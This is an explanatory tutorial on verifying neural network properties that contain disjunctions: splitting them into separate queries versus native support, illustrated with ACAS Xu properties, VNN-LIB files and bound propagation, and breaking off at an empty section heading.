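# Verifying neural network properties that contain "or": splitting into separate queries versus native disjunction support

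## What a neural network verifier is asked to prove

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given region. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, but a verifier must cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, which it does by reasoning about whole ranges of values at once. Research groups have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmark networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, and recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human.

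The fastest verifiers work best on one box of inputs and one list of linear inequalities that must all hold for the outputs. Many useful requirements don't fit this form because they contain an "or". Examples include "the aircraft receives one of two safe advisories" and any rule that covers two separate ranges of inputs. A user can split such a requirement into simpler queries and run a fast verifier on each, or pass the whole formula to a solver such as Marabou, which accepts an "or" directly.

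### Properties, violations and verdicts

A verifier treats the network as a function f that maps a list of input numbers x to a list of output numbers f(x). A property is a claim that, for every x in the input region, f(x) lies in the safe set. In *DNNV*, a framework that translates properties into the formats of different verifiers, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) write a property as an implication from a condition on the input to a condition on the output. In the most familiar case, robustness, the input region holds every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and the safe set holds every output that gives the photograph's label the top score.

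A verifier cannot check every input x individually, so it searches for a counterexample. A counterexample must satisfy the violation condition, which is the negated property: x lies in the input region and f(x) lies outside the safe set. This makes verification an ordinary constraint problem. The unknowns are the values of the inputs, hidden neurons and outputs, and the constraints are the network's arithmetic and the violation condition. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) set up the problem this way in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, and they stress that the verifier must prove that no counterexample can exist, rather than merely fail to find one.

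A verifier returns one of three verdicts. *Sat*, for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists, so the property is false. The verifier normally returns the counterexample too, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. *Unsat* means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds. Newcomers often read these two verdicts the wrong way round. *Unknown* means that the verifier could not decide, because it ran out of time or its approximations were too coarse.

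### Bound propagation on a small network

Most of the networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to get z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). When z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z unchanged; when z is negative, the neuron is inactive and outputs 0. Without ReLU, the whole network would be one linear function and easy to verify. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

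Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It takes an input box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each input, and computes limits on the network's outputs that are guaranteed to hold for every input in the box.

An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons with the sums h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. This first layer comes from a worked example in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021). The output is y = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂), and the property to prove is y < 2.75, so the violation condition is y ≥ 2.75. The true maximum of y is 2, so the correct verdict is unsat.

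The method that needs the least computation passes plain intervals forward. Both h₁ and h₂ lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU output lies in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. Since 4 is above 2.75, the verdict is unknown. The method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, but they share their inputs. They can't both be 2 at once, because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1.

Linear bounds keep that connection. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe the standard method, which goes by the names CROWN and DeepPoly. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. On the range [−2, 2], the curve never rises above the line ½h + 1, which joins its two end points. From below, any line αh with α between 0 and 1 will do. The method then substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain, taking a neuron's upper line where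 the neuron pushes the result up and its lower line where a negative weight reverses the effect. For the upper limit on y, both upper lines apply:

y ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the limit falls from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.75.

All the remaining error comes from the straight lines, which fit better when a neuron's range is narrower. If the range does not cross zero, the neuron is stable, meaning always active or always inactive, and the method needs no approximation for it.

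### Branch and bound

Branch and bound narrows these ranges. Suppose the verifier splits the input box at x₁ = 0 and bounds each half separately. On the left half, h₁ and h₂ both lie in [−2, 1], the upper line becomes (h + 2)/3, and y is at most 4/3. On the right half, they lie in [−1, 2], the line becomes 2(h + 1)/3, and y is at most 8/3, or about 2.67. Both bounds are below 2.75, so the verifier returns unsat after one split. In general, the verifier keeps a list of undecided regions. It splits one region at a time, computes bounds on each part, and tests concrete points there. It drops any part whose bounds rule out a violation, returns sat if a concrete point violates the property, and returns unsat once the list is empty. It can also split on a neuron's phase, with one branch for "active" and one for "inactive", which tends to suit networks with too many inputs to split one at a time.

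### SMT-style search

A second family of verifiers comes from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a branch of automated reasoning in which a logical search over cases works together with a solver for arithmetic. From this side, a ReLU with sum h and output a is itself an "or":

(h ≥ 0 and a = h) or (h ≤ 0 and a = 0).

Once the search has picked one alternative for every neuron, only linear constraints remain, and a linear solver can decide exactly whether they have a solution. The small network has four cases. The output y equals 2x₁ when both neurons are active, x₁ + x₂ when only the first is active, x₁ − x₂ when only the second is active, and 0 when neither is active. None of these can reach 2.75 on the input box, so the solver rejects each case and the verdict is unsat.

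Four cases are easy to check, but n neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to avoid checking most of them. Their solver temporarily lets a neuron's output mismatch its sum, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

Bound-propagation and SMT-style verifiers are more similar than their terminology implies. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex fits the branch-and-bound scheme, with neuron phases as the branches and a relaxed linear problem as the bound. In practice, the two kinds of verifier differ in how they handle each branch. A bound-propagation verifier computes quick linear bounds, usually for many branches in parallel on a graphics processor. An SMT-style verifier gives a linear solver all the constraints of one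 branch together. It also already has a mechanism for choosing between alternatives, which matters when the property itself contains an "or".

### The running example: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that recommends whether the aircraft it protects (the "ownship") should turn to avoid a nearby intruder. Its developers first stored the recommendations in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified avionics hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

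Every network has the same layout. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship, and the two speeds. Six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons follow, and then five outputs, one score per advisory. Write them as

- y₀ for clear of conflict (no turn needed),
- y₁ for weak left and y₂ for weak right, turns of 1.5 degrees per second,
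- y₃ for strong left and y₄ for strong right, turns of 3 degrees per second.

The system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and researchers have used them ever since. In 2017 Reluplex needed about 110 hours in total to prove the first property on 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four. It also timed out on property 7, and took 11 hours to find a counterexample to property 8. VNN-COMP now makes 186 instances from the set, each pairing one property with one network, and allows 116 seconds for each. In 2026 three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) solved all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

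The same results show how much of this is due to branching. Ladner and colleagues also report on SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that searches for counterexamples by following the network's gradients, then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 38 of the counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. The networks are tiny by current standards, with 13,000 parameters each, yet a single pass of bounds was too loose to prove most of the true instances.

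### What the formulas look like

An atom is a single linear inequality, such as y₀ ≤ y₁: clear of conflict scores no higher than weak left. A conjunction joins atoms with "and". "The advisory is clear of conflict" is a conjunction of four atoms:

y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₀ ≤ y₂ and y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄.

A disjunction joins alternatives with "or", and each alternative may itself be a conjunction. For example, "the advisory is a strong turn" means that either y₃ or y₄ is the lowest score. Each of these two alternatives is a conjunction of four atoms.

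Verifiers read such formulas from text files in a common format, VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give its current grammar, in which a file declares the network's inputs and outputs and then lists assertions about them. The connective comes first, so the conjunction above reads

`(assert (and (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2]) (<= Y[0] Y[3]) (<= Y[0] Y[4])))`

In the competition, these files describe the counterexample, not the property itself. Negating a property swaps "and" with "or", so the "or" may appear in the property or in its violation condition. Property 3 states that the networks never advise clear of conflict when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Its violation condition is the single conjunction just shown. Property 5 states that one network advises strong right when an intruder is close and coming from the left. This property is a conjunction,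 so its violation condition is a disjunction, which holds when some other score is lower than y₄. Property 7 forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, and its violation condition is the disjunction of two four-atom conjunctions. Property 8 allows either clear of conflict or weak left. A violation must rule out both advisories, so its violation condition is an "and" of two "or"s.

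### Why "or" is harder than "and"

Each atom holds on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible scores. A conjunction holds where all of its atoms do, and this region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear solver can therefore take all the atoms of a conjunction in one call. A bound-propagation verifier may need only one atom, since an atom that fails across the whole box rules out the conjunction. For property 3, a lower limit above zero on y₀ − y₁ proves that weak left always beats clear of conflict, so the verifier doesn't need to check the other three atoms.

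A union of convex regions is generally not convex, as property 7 shows. If the five scores, from y₀ to y₄, are (0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0, 2), strong left is lowest, and if they are (0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 2, 0), strong right is lowest. Both cases violate the property. At their midpoint, (0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1), clear of conflict is lowest, so the property holds. Any linear inequality that holds at both end points also holds at the midpoint, so no list of linear inequalities joined by "and" can cover both kinds of violation and exclude the midpoint. A verifier that used the smallest convex region containing both kinds of violation could therefore report a counterexample in which the aircraft receives a safe advisory. To avoid that, it has to rule out strong left and strong right separately, each with its own failing atom or its own call to the linear solver.

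## Turning a property with "or" into separate queries

A user can separate the alternatives before running a verifier, using only ordinary logic to rewrite the property as a list of conjunctive queries. Each query is satisfiable if some input in its box makes every atom of its conjunction true. Researchers first did this rewriting by hand. According to Shriver and colleagues, the original ACAS Xu benchmark came with a custom version of Reluplex for each property. Several tools now do the rewriting automatically.

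### The procedure

1. Write the property as an implication: for every input x, if x satisfies the input condition P, then the outputs f(x) satisfy the output condition Q.
2. Negate it. An implication fails only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so the violation condition is "P and not Q".
3. Push the "not" inwards until it reaches the atoms. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", and "not (A or B)" becomes "(not A) and (not B)". At an atom, the "not" flips the comparison, so "not (a ≤ b)" becomes a > b.
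4. Distribute "and" over "or". Replace "A and (B or C)" with "(A and B) or (A and C)" until no "or" remains inside an "and". The result is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of conjunctions, and each conjunction is one disjunct.
5. Give each disjunct to the verifier as a query of its own.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, which presents a specification language of that name, work through a small example. A neural network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. Its inputs are the current and previous readings of a position sensor, x₀ and x₁, and its output y is a change in sideways velocity. Whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the network must satisfy

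−1.25 < y + 2x₀ − x₁ < 1.25.

This output condition joins two atoms with "and", so step 3 turns it into an "or" in which the middle expression is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. Step 4 copies the input condition's four atoms, two limits for each reading, into both alternatives, and step 5 gives two queries of five atoms each. Marabou proved both unsat in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop, for a network of more than 20,000 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues used this result in a larger proof that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor errs by at most 0.25.

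This swap of "and" and "or" affects only the output condition. Step 2 does not negate the input condition P, so an "or" between two input ranges stays an "or", and each range needs its own queries.

Negating a property exchanges "and" and "or", so some properties with "or" need only one query. Shriver and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies pictures of clothing, with the property that if the label is "coat", then "pullover" must score at least as high as "sneaker". This implication is equivalent to "the label is not coat, or pullover scores at least as high as sneaker". Its negation is a single conjunction, "coat has the highest score, and pullover scores below sneaker".

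A query with no "or" may still be unsuitable for some verifiers. The car's inequality, for example, mixes inputs and outputs in one atom. Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou because the verifiers they knew of that relied on intervals or abstract interpretation (the family that includes bound propagation) could not handle such atoms.

### Why the separate verdicts settle the property

Step 5 works because some input satisfies "D₁ or D₂" exactly when some input satisfies D₁ or some input satisfies D₂. The property therefore holds if every query returns unsat, and it fails if any query returns sat. If no query returns sat and at least one returns unknown, the property remains undecided. A user can stop at the first sat, but proving the property requires running every query.

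All the atoms of one conjunction must stay in the same query, because different inputs might satisfy them separately even when no single input satisfies them all. For example, one input to the car's network might push the expression below −1.25 and another might push it above 1.25, but no single input can do both.

DNNV automates the procedure, and Shriver and colleagues prove that it is correct. Their Algorithm 1 takes a network N and a property φ, computes the DNF of "not φ", and goes through the disjuncts one at a time. For each disjunct, it separates the input atoms from the output atoms. It then rewrites every output atom with the variables on the left, a constant on the right and ≤ in between, and collects the coefficients in a matrix A and the constants in a vector b. The output atoms hold exactly when Ay ≤ b. For the disjunct "y₂ is below both y₀ and y₁", the rows of A are

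(−1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1, 0, 0),

and both entries of b are 0, apart from a tiny reduction that accounts for the strict inequality. The solutions of Ay ≤ b form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides. The algorithm finally builds a new verification problem, which fails exactly when an input that satisfies the disjunct's input atoms leads to an output in this polytope. It does this by adding layers to the network, so that every problem in the list has the same simple output condition.

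By Theorem 1, N satisfies φ exactly when every problem in the list holds. If φ is false, some input x satisfies "not φ" and therefore at least one disjunct of the equivalent DNF. By one lemma, Ay ≤ b is equivalent to the output atoms, and by another, the added layers correctly separate outputs inside the polytope from outputs outside it. So x violates the problem for that disjunct. Conversely, an input that violates any of the problems satisfies a disjunct and therefore "not φ", so it is a counterexample to φ. The proof needs linear atoms, but it works for any number of disjuncts, whether or not they overlap.

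Shriver and colleagues compared 13 verifiers on 19 sets of benchmarks. DNNV increased the number of verifier-benchmark pairs that worked from 68 to 166, out of 223 that could possibly be supported. Some of the gain came from rewriting properties, and some from simplifying networks and translating file formats.

### Quantifiers and conditionals in Vehicle

Vehicle accepts a richer language than the five steps cover. Its users can write "for all", "there exists" and "if … then … else", and the compiler has to remove all three. The 2022 compiler first checks which quantifiers a property uses. If the property uses only "there exists", it already has the form of a query, so the compiler leaves it unchanged. If it uses only "for all", the compiler negates it. If it uses both, the compiler stops with an error.

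The compiler then replaces "if a then b else c" with "(a implies b) and (not a implies c)". This works only when b and c are true-or-false statements, so when they are numbers, the compiler first moves the conditional outwards. For instance, "(if a then x else x + 2) ≥ 8" becomes "if a then x ≥ 8 else x + 2 ≥ 8". Finally, the compiler rewrites implications using "or", converts the formula to DNF and writes one query per disjunct.

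*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a newer compiler that keeps more of the original structure by producing a tree of queries. Each "and" or "or" outside the quantifiers becomes a branching point, and each quantified part becomes a leaf, which holds a list of queries with an implied "or" between them. A "there exists" leaf is true if any of its queries is sat. For a "for all" leaf, the compiler negates the formula and marks the leaf as negated, so the leaf is true only if all its queries are unsat.

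The tree matters because an "or" outside the quantifier means something different from an "or" inside it. Compare these two requirements for one ACAS Xu network:

- For every input in the region, the advisory is weak left or weak right.
- For every input in the region the advisory is weak left, or for every input in the region it is weak right.

The first property allows the advisory to change from one input to the next, while the second requires the same advisory for every input. A user who puts the "or" in the wrong place therefore gets a correct answer about a property they didn't intend to check. The second property gives a tree with two leaves of four queries each, and it holds if all four queries in either leaf are unsat.

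Even the newer compiler rejects nested quantifiers of different kinds, such as "for every a there is some b". Verifiers and the VNN-LIB format support only queries about whether a satisfying input exists.

The compiler can, however, translate between the user's quantities and the network's. A VNN-LIB file can refer only to the network's own variables. Suppose a property is about a₀ and a₁, but the network receives x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁. The compiler solves these equations to get a₀ = ½(x₀ + x₁) and a₁ = ½(x₀ − x₁), and substitutes the results. If different alternatives of an "or" need different solutions, the compiler splits the query further. On a set of representative specifications, compilation time grew only linearly with the number of network inputs.

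### The query as VNN-LIB text

A VNN-LIB 2.0 file begins with a version number. After that, the first of the two queries about the car reads:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -3.25) (<= X[0] 3.25)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -3.25) (<= X[1] 3.25)))
(assert (<= (+ Y[0] (* 2.0 X[0]) (- X[1])) -1.25))
```

The second query differs only in its last line, which has `>=` in place of the first `<=` and 1.25 in place of −1.25. An input satisfies the query only if it makes every assertion true, so three separate assertions mean the same as a single assertion that joins them with "and".

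The grammar that Roy and colleagues published in 2026 lets users nest "and" and "or" to any depth. An atom compares two arithmetic expressions with `<`, `<=`, `>`, `>=`, `==` or `!=`. The grammar has no "not" and no quantifiers, but users need neither after steps 2 and 3, because the "there exists" is implicit and the negation of each comparison is another of the six. `!=` is the only comparison that introduces an "or", since a ≠ b means "a < b or a > b".

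VNN-LIB therefore allows an unsplit violation condition, and step 4 is there to suit the verifiers. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* that most leading verifiers work best when the output condition is a plain "and" or a plain "or" of atoms, although the format allows any combination. Developers who want to do their own splitting can start from the Python package *vnnlib*, which parses a file into a syntax tree and can also produce the compiled form that earlier competitions used.

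Version 2.0 has the same connectives and comparisons as version 1.0, but it defines them properly. Roy and colleagues list four faults in the older version:

- It had no formal grammar, so developers of verifiers implemented incompatible variants.
- It assumed one network with one input and one output. Users who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into one model file first.
- It had no numeric types, so users could not specify whether a verifier should reason about real numbers or about the rounded numbers that computers use.
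- It had no formal semantics, meaning no exact definition of the mathematical problem that a file describes. Without one, nobody could prove that a tool preserves a formula's meaning when it splits it.

Version 2.0 adds a grammar, support for several networks and for hidden layers, a type for every variable, and a formal semantics. Roy and colleagues also encoded the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its parts are consistent. The type `real` in the query above explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the result may be wrong when the network runs on a computer.

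### Two safe advisories, worked in full

Property 8 of ACAS Xu, which allows either clear of conflict or weak left, applies when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. Its output condition Q is

(y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₀ ≤ y₂ and y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄) or (y₁ ≤ y₀ and y₁ ≤ y₂ and y₁ ≤ y₃ and y₁ ≤ y₄).

Steps 2 and 3 turn this into

(y₁ < y₀ or y₂ < y₀ or y₃ < y₀ or y₄ < y₀) and (y₀ < y₁ or y₂ < y₁ or y₃ < y₁ or y₄ < y₁).

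In words, at least one other output scores better than clear of conflict, and at least one other output scores better than weak left. This is conjunctive normal form (CNF), an "and" of clauses in which each clause is an "or" of atoms. Step 4 converts it to DNF by taking one atom from each clause in every possible combination, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 disjuncts.

The same violation has a shorter description. If neither safe advisory has the lowest score, then one of the three unsafe advisories must score below both of them. Let Bₖ stand for "yₖ < y₀ and yₖ < y₁". The violation condition is then "B₂ or B₃ or B₄", with three disjuncts of two atoms each.

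The table below shows how the 16 disjuncts relate to these three. Each cell gives a condition that its row and column atoms together imply.

| | y₀ < y₁ | y₂ < y₁ | y₃ < y₁ | y₄ < y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ < y₀ | contradiction | B₂ | B₃ | B₄ |
| y₂ < y₀ | B₂ | B₂ exactly | B₂ or B₃ | B₂ or B₄ |
| y₃ < y₀ | B₃ | B₂ or B₃ | B₃ exactly | B₃ or B₄ |
| y₄ < y₀ | B₄ | B₂ or B₄ | B₃ or B₄ | B₄ exactly |

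The top left cell requires y₁ < y₀ and y₀ < y₁, which is impossible. The cell to its right requires y₁ < y₀ and y₂ < y₁. Together these give y₂ < y₁ < y₀, so y₂ is below both safe scores and B₂ already covers the case. The other cells in the first row and first column work the same way.

The cell for "y₂ < y₀ and y₃ < y₁" needs a different argument. The lower of y₂ and y₃ must be below both y₀ and y₁, so B₂ or B₃ holds. For example, the scores (1, 2, 0, 1.5, 3) satisfy both atoms, and y₂ = 0 is below both safe scores.

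Every possible disjunct therefore implies B₂, B₃ or B₄, and all three are among the 16, so the long and short forms are equivalent. Of the 16 disjuncts, one is contradictory, 12 are redundant and three remain.

A program that simplifies the list can miss redundant disjuncts. If it only checks whether one disjunct lies inside another, it removes the contradiction and the six chains but keeps the six mixed cases, such as "y₂ < y₀ and y₃ < y₁", because each lies inside the union of two of the Bₖ but not inside either one alone. It then produces nine queries instead of three.

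Users can avoid the problem by writing the property in CNF from the start. For property 8, this means saying that each unsafe advisory loses to at least one safe advisory:

(y₀ ≤ y₂ or y₁ ≤ y₂) and (y₀ ≤ y₃ or y₁ ≤ y₃) and (y₀ ≤ y₄ or y₁ ≤ y₄).

Negating a property in CNF gives a DNF directly, with one disjunct per clause. If the property is in DNF, its negation is a CNF, which step 4 expands into a DNF. The number of disjuncts in that expansion is the product of the clause sizes.

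The query for B₂ looks like this, with the input limits that Katz and colleagues set for property 8:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 60760.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -3.141592) (<= X[1] -2.356194)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] -0.1) (<= X[2] 0.1)))
(assert (and (>= X[3] 600.0) (<= X[3] 1200.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[4] 600.0) (<= X[4] 1200.0)))
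(assert (and (< Y[2] Y[0]) (< Y[2] Y[1])))
```

The limits are in feet, radians and feet per second, so they need rescaling if the network takes rescaled inputs. The other two queries have `Y[3]` or `Y[4]` in place of `Y[2]`. The "or" between the two safe advisories becomes the "and" in the last line.

Katz and colleagues found a counterexample to property 8, an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. With the property split into three queries, a sat verdict on any one would have exposed the discrepancy.

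### How the count depends on the number of safe labels

The same reasoning works for any classifier with m labels, of which s are safe. The negated property has one clause for each safe label, and each clause lists the m − 1 labels that could beat it. Distributing gives (m − 1)ˢ disjuncts.

To simplify, take any input that violates the property and look at the safe label with the best score. Some label beats it, and that label can't be safe, so it must be an unsafe label that beats all the safe ones. The violation condition therefore needs only one disjunct per unsafe label, or m − s in total, with s atoms in each. For the five ACAS Xu advisories, the numbers are:

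| Safe advisories | Disjuncts before simplifying | Disjuncts after simplifying | Atoms in each | ACAS Xu properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5, 6, 9, 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 256 | 1 | 4 | 3, 4 |

Adding safe labels makes the expanded formula much longer, but it shortens the simplified formula because there are fewer ways to violate a more permissive property.

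Each property in the first row requires one particular advisory: strong right for property 5, strong left for property 9, and clear of conflict for properties 6 and 10, which concern distant intruders. Property 6 also covers two separate ranges for the angle to the intruder, so it needs eight queries, four for each range.

Katz and colleagues worded properties 3, 4 and 7 in terms of what the network must not do, which avoids the large counts in the table. Properties 3 and 4 forbid the "clear of conflict" advisory, so the violation condition for each is a single conjunction. The count of 256 arises only if a user instead lists the four permitted advisories and expands the result.

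Each of the two disjuncts of property 7 has four atoms instead of three, because it also compares the two strong turns with each other. A user can drop that comparison without changing the set of violations, because if either strong turn scores lower than all three safe advisories, the lower-scoring strong turn has the lowest score overall.

Properties 1 and 2 don't fit the table because they don't specify a set of safe advisories. Property 1 requires the score for clear of conflict to be at most 1500, so its violation is the single atom y₀ > 1500. Property 2 requires that clear of conflict never has the highest score, meaning it is never the worst choice, so its violation is one conjunction of four atoms.

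Simplification also helps with more complicated conditions. Afzal and colleagues define a relaxed form of robustness, in which a misclassification counts only if the network is confident about it. In their setting, the network predicts the label with the highest score. Its confidence is a percentage that depends on exponentials of the scores, so they replace "confidence is below b percent" with a linear condition that guarantees it: no label's score exceeds all the others by δ = −ln(100/b − 1) or more. For a threshold of 80 percent, δ is about 1.39.

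A violation then requires that some label leads all the others by δ and that some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. With ten possible leaders and nine wrong labels, the expansion has 90 disjuncts. In nine of them the correct label leads, which contradicts the second requirement. In the other 81 a wrong label leads, so the second requirement follows. Only nine different cases remain, one for each wrong label, with nine atoms in each.

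Another of their properties requires that either the top label or the top pair of labels stays the same under small changes to the input. Let a and b be the original first and second labels. With ten labels, there are nine atoms for the ways a could lose first place and 16 for the ways a label outside the pair could overtake a or b. The property is violated only when both happen. Expanding that condition gives 9 × 16 = 144 disjuncts, but these reduce to eight single atoms, one for each label other than a and b that could score higher than a. If none of them does, a is either still first or second behind b, and the property holds in both cases.

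### When the count stays large

These reductions work because the atoms all compare scores from the same ranking, so some combinations imply or exclude others. Atoms about unrelated outputs can't be reduced this way. Suppose a system has n backup channels, each with k limits on its own outputs, and the property requires at least one channel to stay within all its limits. In a violation, every channel breaks at least one limit. This gives n clauses of k atoms each, which expand to kⁿ disjuncts, or 59,049 for ten channels with three limits each.

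Any equivalent DNF needs at least kⁿ disjuncts. Suppose a channel breaks a limit when the corresponding output is zero or less. Each of the kⁿ ways to choose one limit per channel gives a point where the chosen outputs are −1 and all the others are 2. Every one of these points violates the property. Any two of them differ in their choice for at least one channel. At their midpoint, the two outputs chosen for that channel are both ½ and its other outputs are 2, so the channel is within all its limits and the property holds. As with the two strong turns in property 7, no single conjunction can cover both points and exclude the midpoint, so each of the kⁿ points needs its own disjunct.

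Inequations cause the same growth when a violation condition joins them with "and". Each of n atoms of the form yᵢ ≠ cᵢ doubles the number of disjuncts, for a total of 2ⁿ, which is more than a million when n is 20. If "or" joins them instead, there are only 2n disjuncts. This happens when the property requires all n outputs to equal their targets, because a single output that misses its target violates the property.

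When the inequations compare scores with each other, some combinations are contradictory, but many remain. Requiring five scores to be all different takes ten inequations and gives 1,024 disjuncts. Only 120 of these are consistent, one for each order of the scores. All 120 are necessary, since any straight line between two points with different orders passes through a tie.

For classifiers with many labels, "the correct label stays in the top k" is the most expensive of these properties. It fails when at least k other labels score higher than the correct one. The DNF needs one disjunct for every group of k labels that could do this, which makes

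C(m − 1, k) = (m − 1)! / (k! (m − 1 − k)!)

disjuncts of k atoms each. For m = 10 and k = 2, this is 36. For m = 1000 and k = 5, it is about 8.2 × 10¹². A computer that settled a million queries per second would need 95 days to get through them.

The midpoint argument applies here too. For each group of k labels, there is a point where those labels score 1 above the correct label and all the others score 2 below it. At the midpoint between the points for two different groups, only the labels in both groups still score above the correct label. There are fewer than k such labels, so the property holds at the midpoint.

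Even the small case can produce far too many disjuncts if the property is worded carelessly. A user might express "in the top 2 of 10" as "the correct label beats all the others, with one possible exception". This gives nine alternatives, one per exception, each with eight atoms. The negation then has nine clauses of eight atoms, which expand to 8⁹ = 134,217,728 disjuncts before simplification, when only 36 are necessary.

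Afzal and colleagues use a different definition of top-k robustness, which requires only that the *set* of the top k labels stay the same and takes far less computation to check. The property fails if any label outside the set scores higher than any label inside it. The violation condition is therefore an "or" of k(m − k) single atoms, or 16 for m = 10 and k = 2, and 4,975 for m = 1000 and k = 5.

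One definition implies the other, but not the reverse. If the correct label starts in the top k and the top-k set never changes, the correct label stays in the top k. A user who needs only the weaker property can therefore try the 4,975 atoms first. If all of them are unsat, the weaker property holds too. If one is sat, some label can leave the top five, and the user still has to find out whether the correct label can leave.

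## Proving one query by bound propagation

To return unsat on one query from the splitting procedure, a bound-propagation verifier computes a lower bound for each of the query's atoms. The verifier can fail to return unsat even when the property holds and the bounds are exact.

### The specification matrix

Like DNNV, the verifier writes each output atom as c · y ≤ t, where c is a list of coefficients and t is a constant. It stacks the coefficient lists as the rows of a specification matrix C. For the ACAS Xu query "weak right scores below both clear of conflict and weak left", C has two rows, one for y₂ − y₀ and one for y₂ − y₁.

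Let rᵢ(x) = cᵢ · f(x) − tᵢ be the value of row i at x. The atom holds when rᵢ(x) ≤ 0. If the verifier proves that rᵢ(x) > 0 on the whole box, no input there satisfies the atom, and the verifier has refuted the row. For a strict atom, with < in place of ≤, a lower bound of 0 is enough to refute the row.

Bounds on the rows are more useful than bounds on the separate outputs. Suppose y₀ ranges over [0, 1] and y₁ is always y₀ + 0.5. The separate ranges, [0, 1] and [0.5, 1.5], overlap, so they cannot rule out y₁ ≤ y₀. The row y₁ − y₀ is always 0.5, which rules it out. Luna, LeCates and Wu's bound propagator, therefore appends C to the network as a final layer. This layer is linear, so backward substitution passes through it without approximation.

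The small network from the introduction shows how one backward pass bounds all the rows. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and its hidden neurons output a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Take the two rows a₁ − a₂ and a₂ − a₁, so that C is

(1, −1)
(−1, 1).

As before, the upper line is ½h + 1 and the lower line is αh. Set α = ½. In the top row, a₁ has a positive coefficient and takes its lower line, while a₂ has a negative coefficient and takes its upper line. In the bottom row, the lines are the other way round. Passing back through the ReLUs turns the coefficients into (½, −½) and (−½, ½), with a constant of −1 in each row. Multiplying by the first layer's weights gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), so

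a₁ − a₂ ≥ x₂ − 1 ≥ −2 and a₂ − a₁ ≥ −x₂ − 1 ≥ −2.

Each layer needs one matrix multiplication, however many rows C has. The rows also share the intermediate bounds, which are the ranges [−2, 2] in this example. Most of the computation usually goes into these bounds. Luna first computes them with plain intervals, then runs extra backward passes to tighten the ranges of neurons that might be active or inactive. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) notes that hidden neurons typically outnumber the output rows by several orders of magnitude. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, and the query about weak right adds only two rows.

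In code, C is a single argument to the `compute_bounds` method of auto_LiRPA, the Python library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN. ADA Research documents a function that builds C from the target label and passes it to this method. By default, the function requests only lower bounds, which are all that is needed to refute a row.

### Every row or any row

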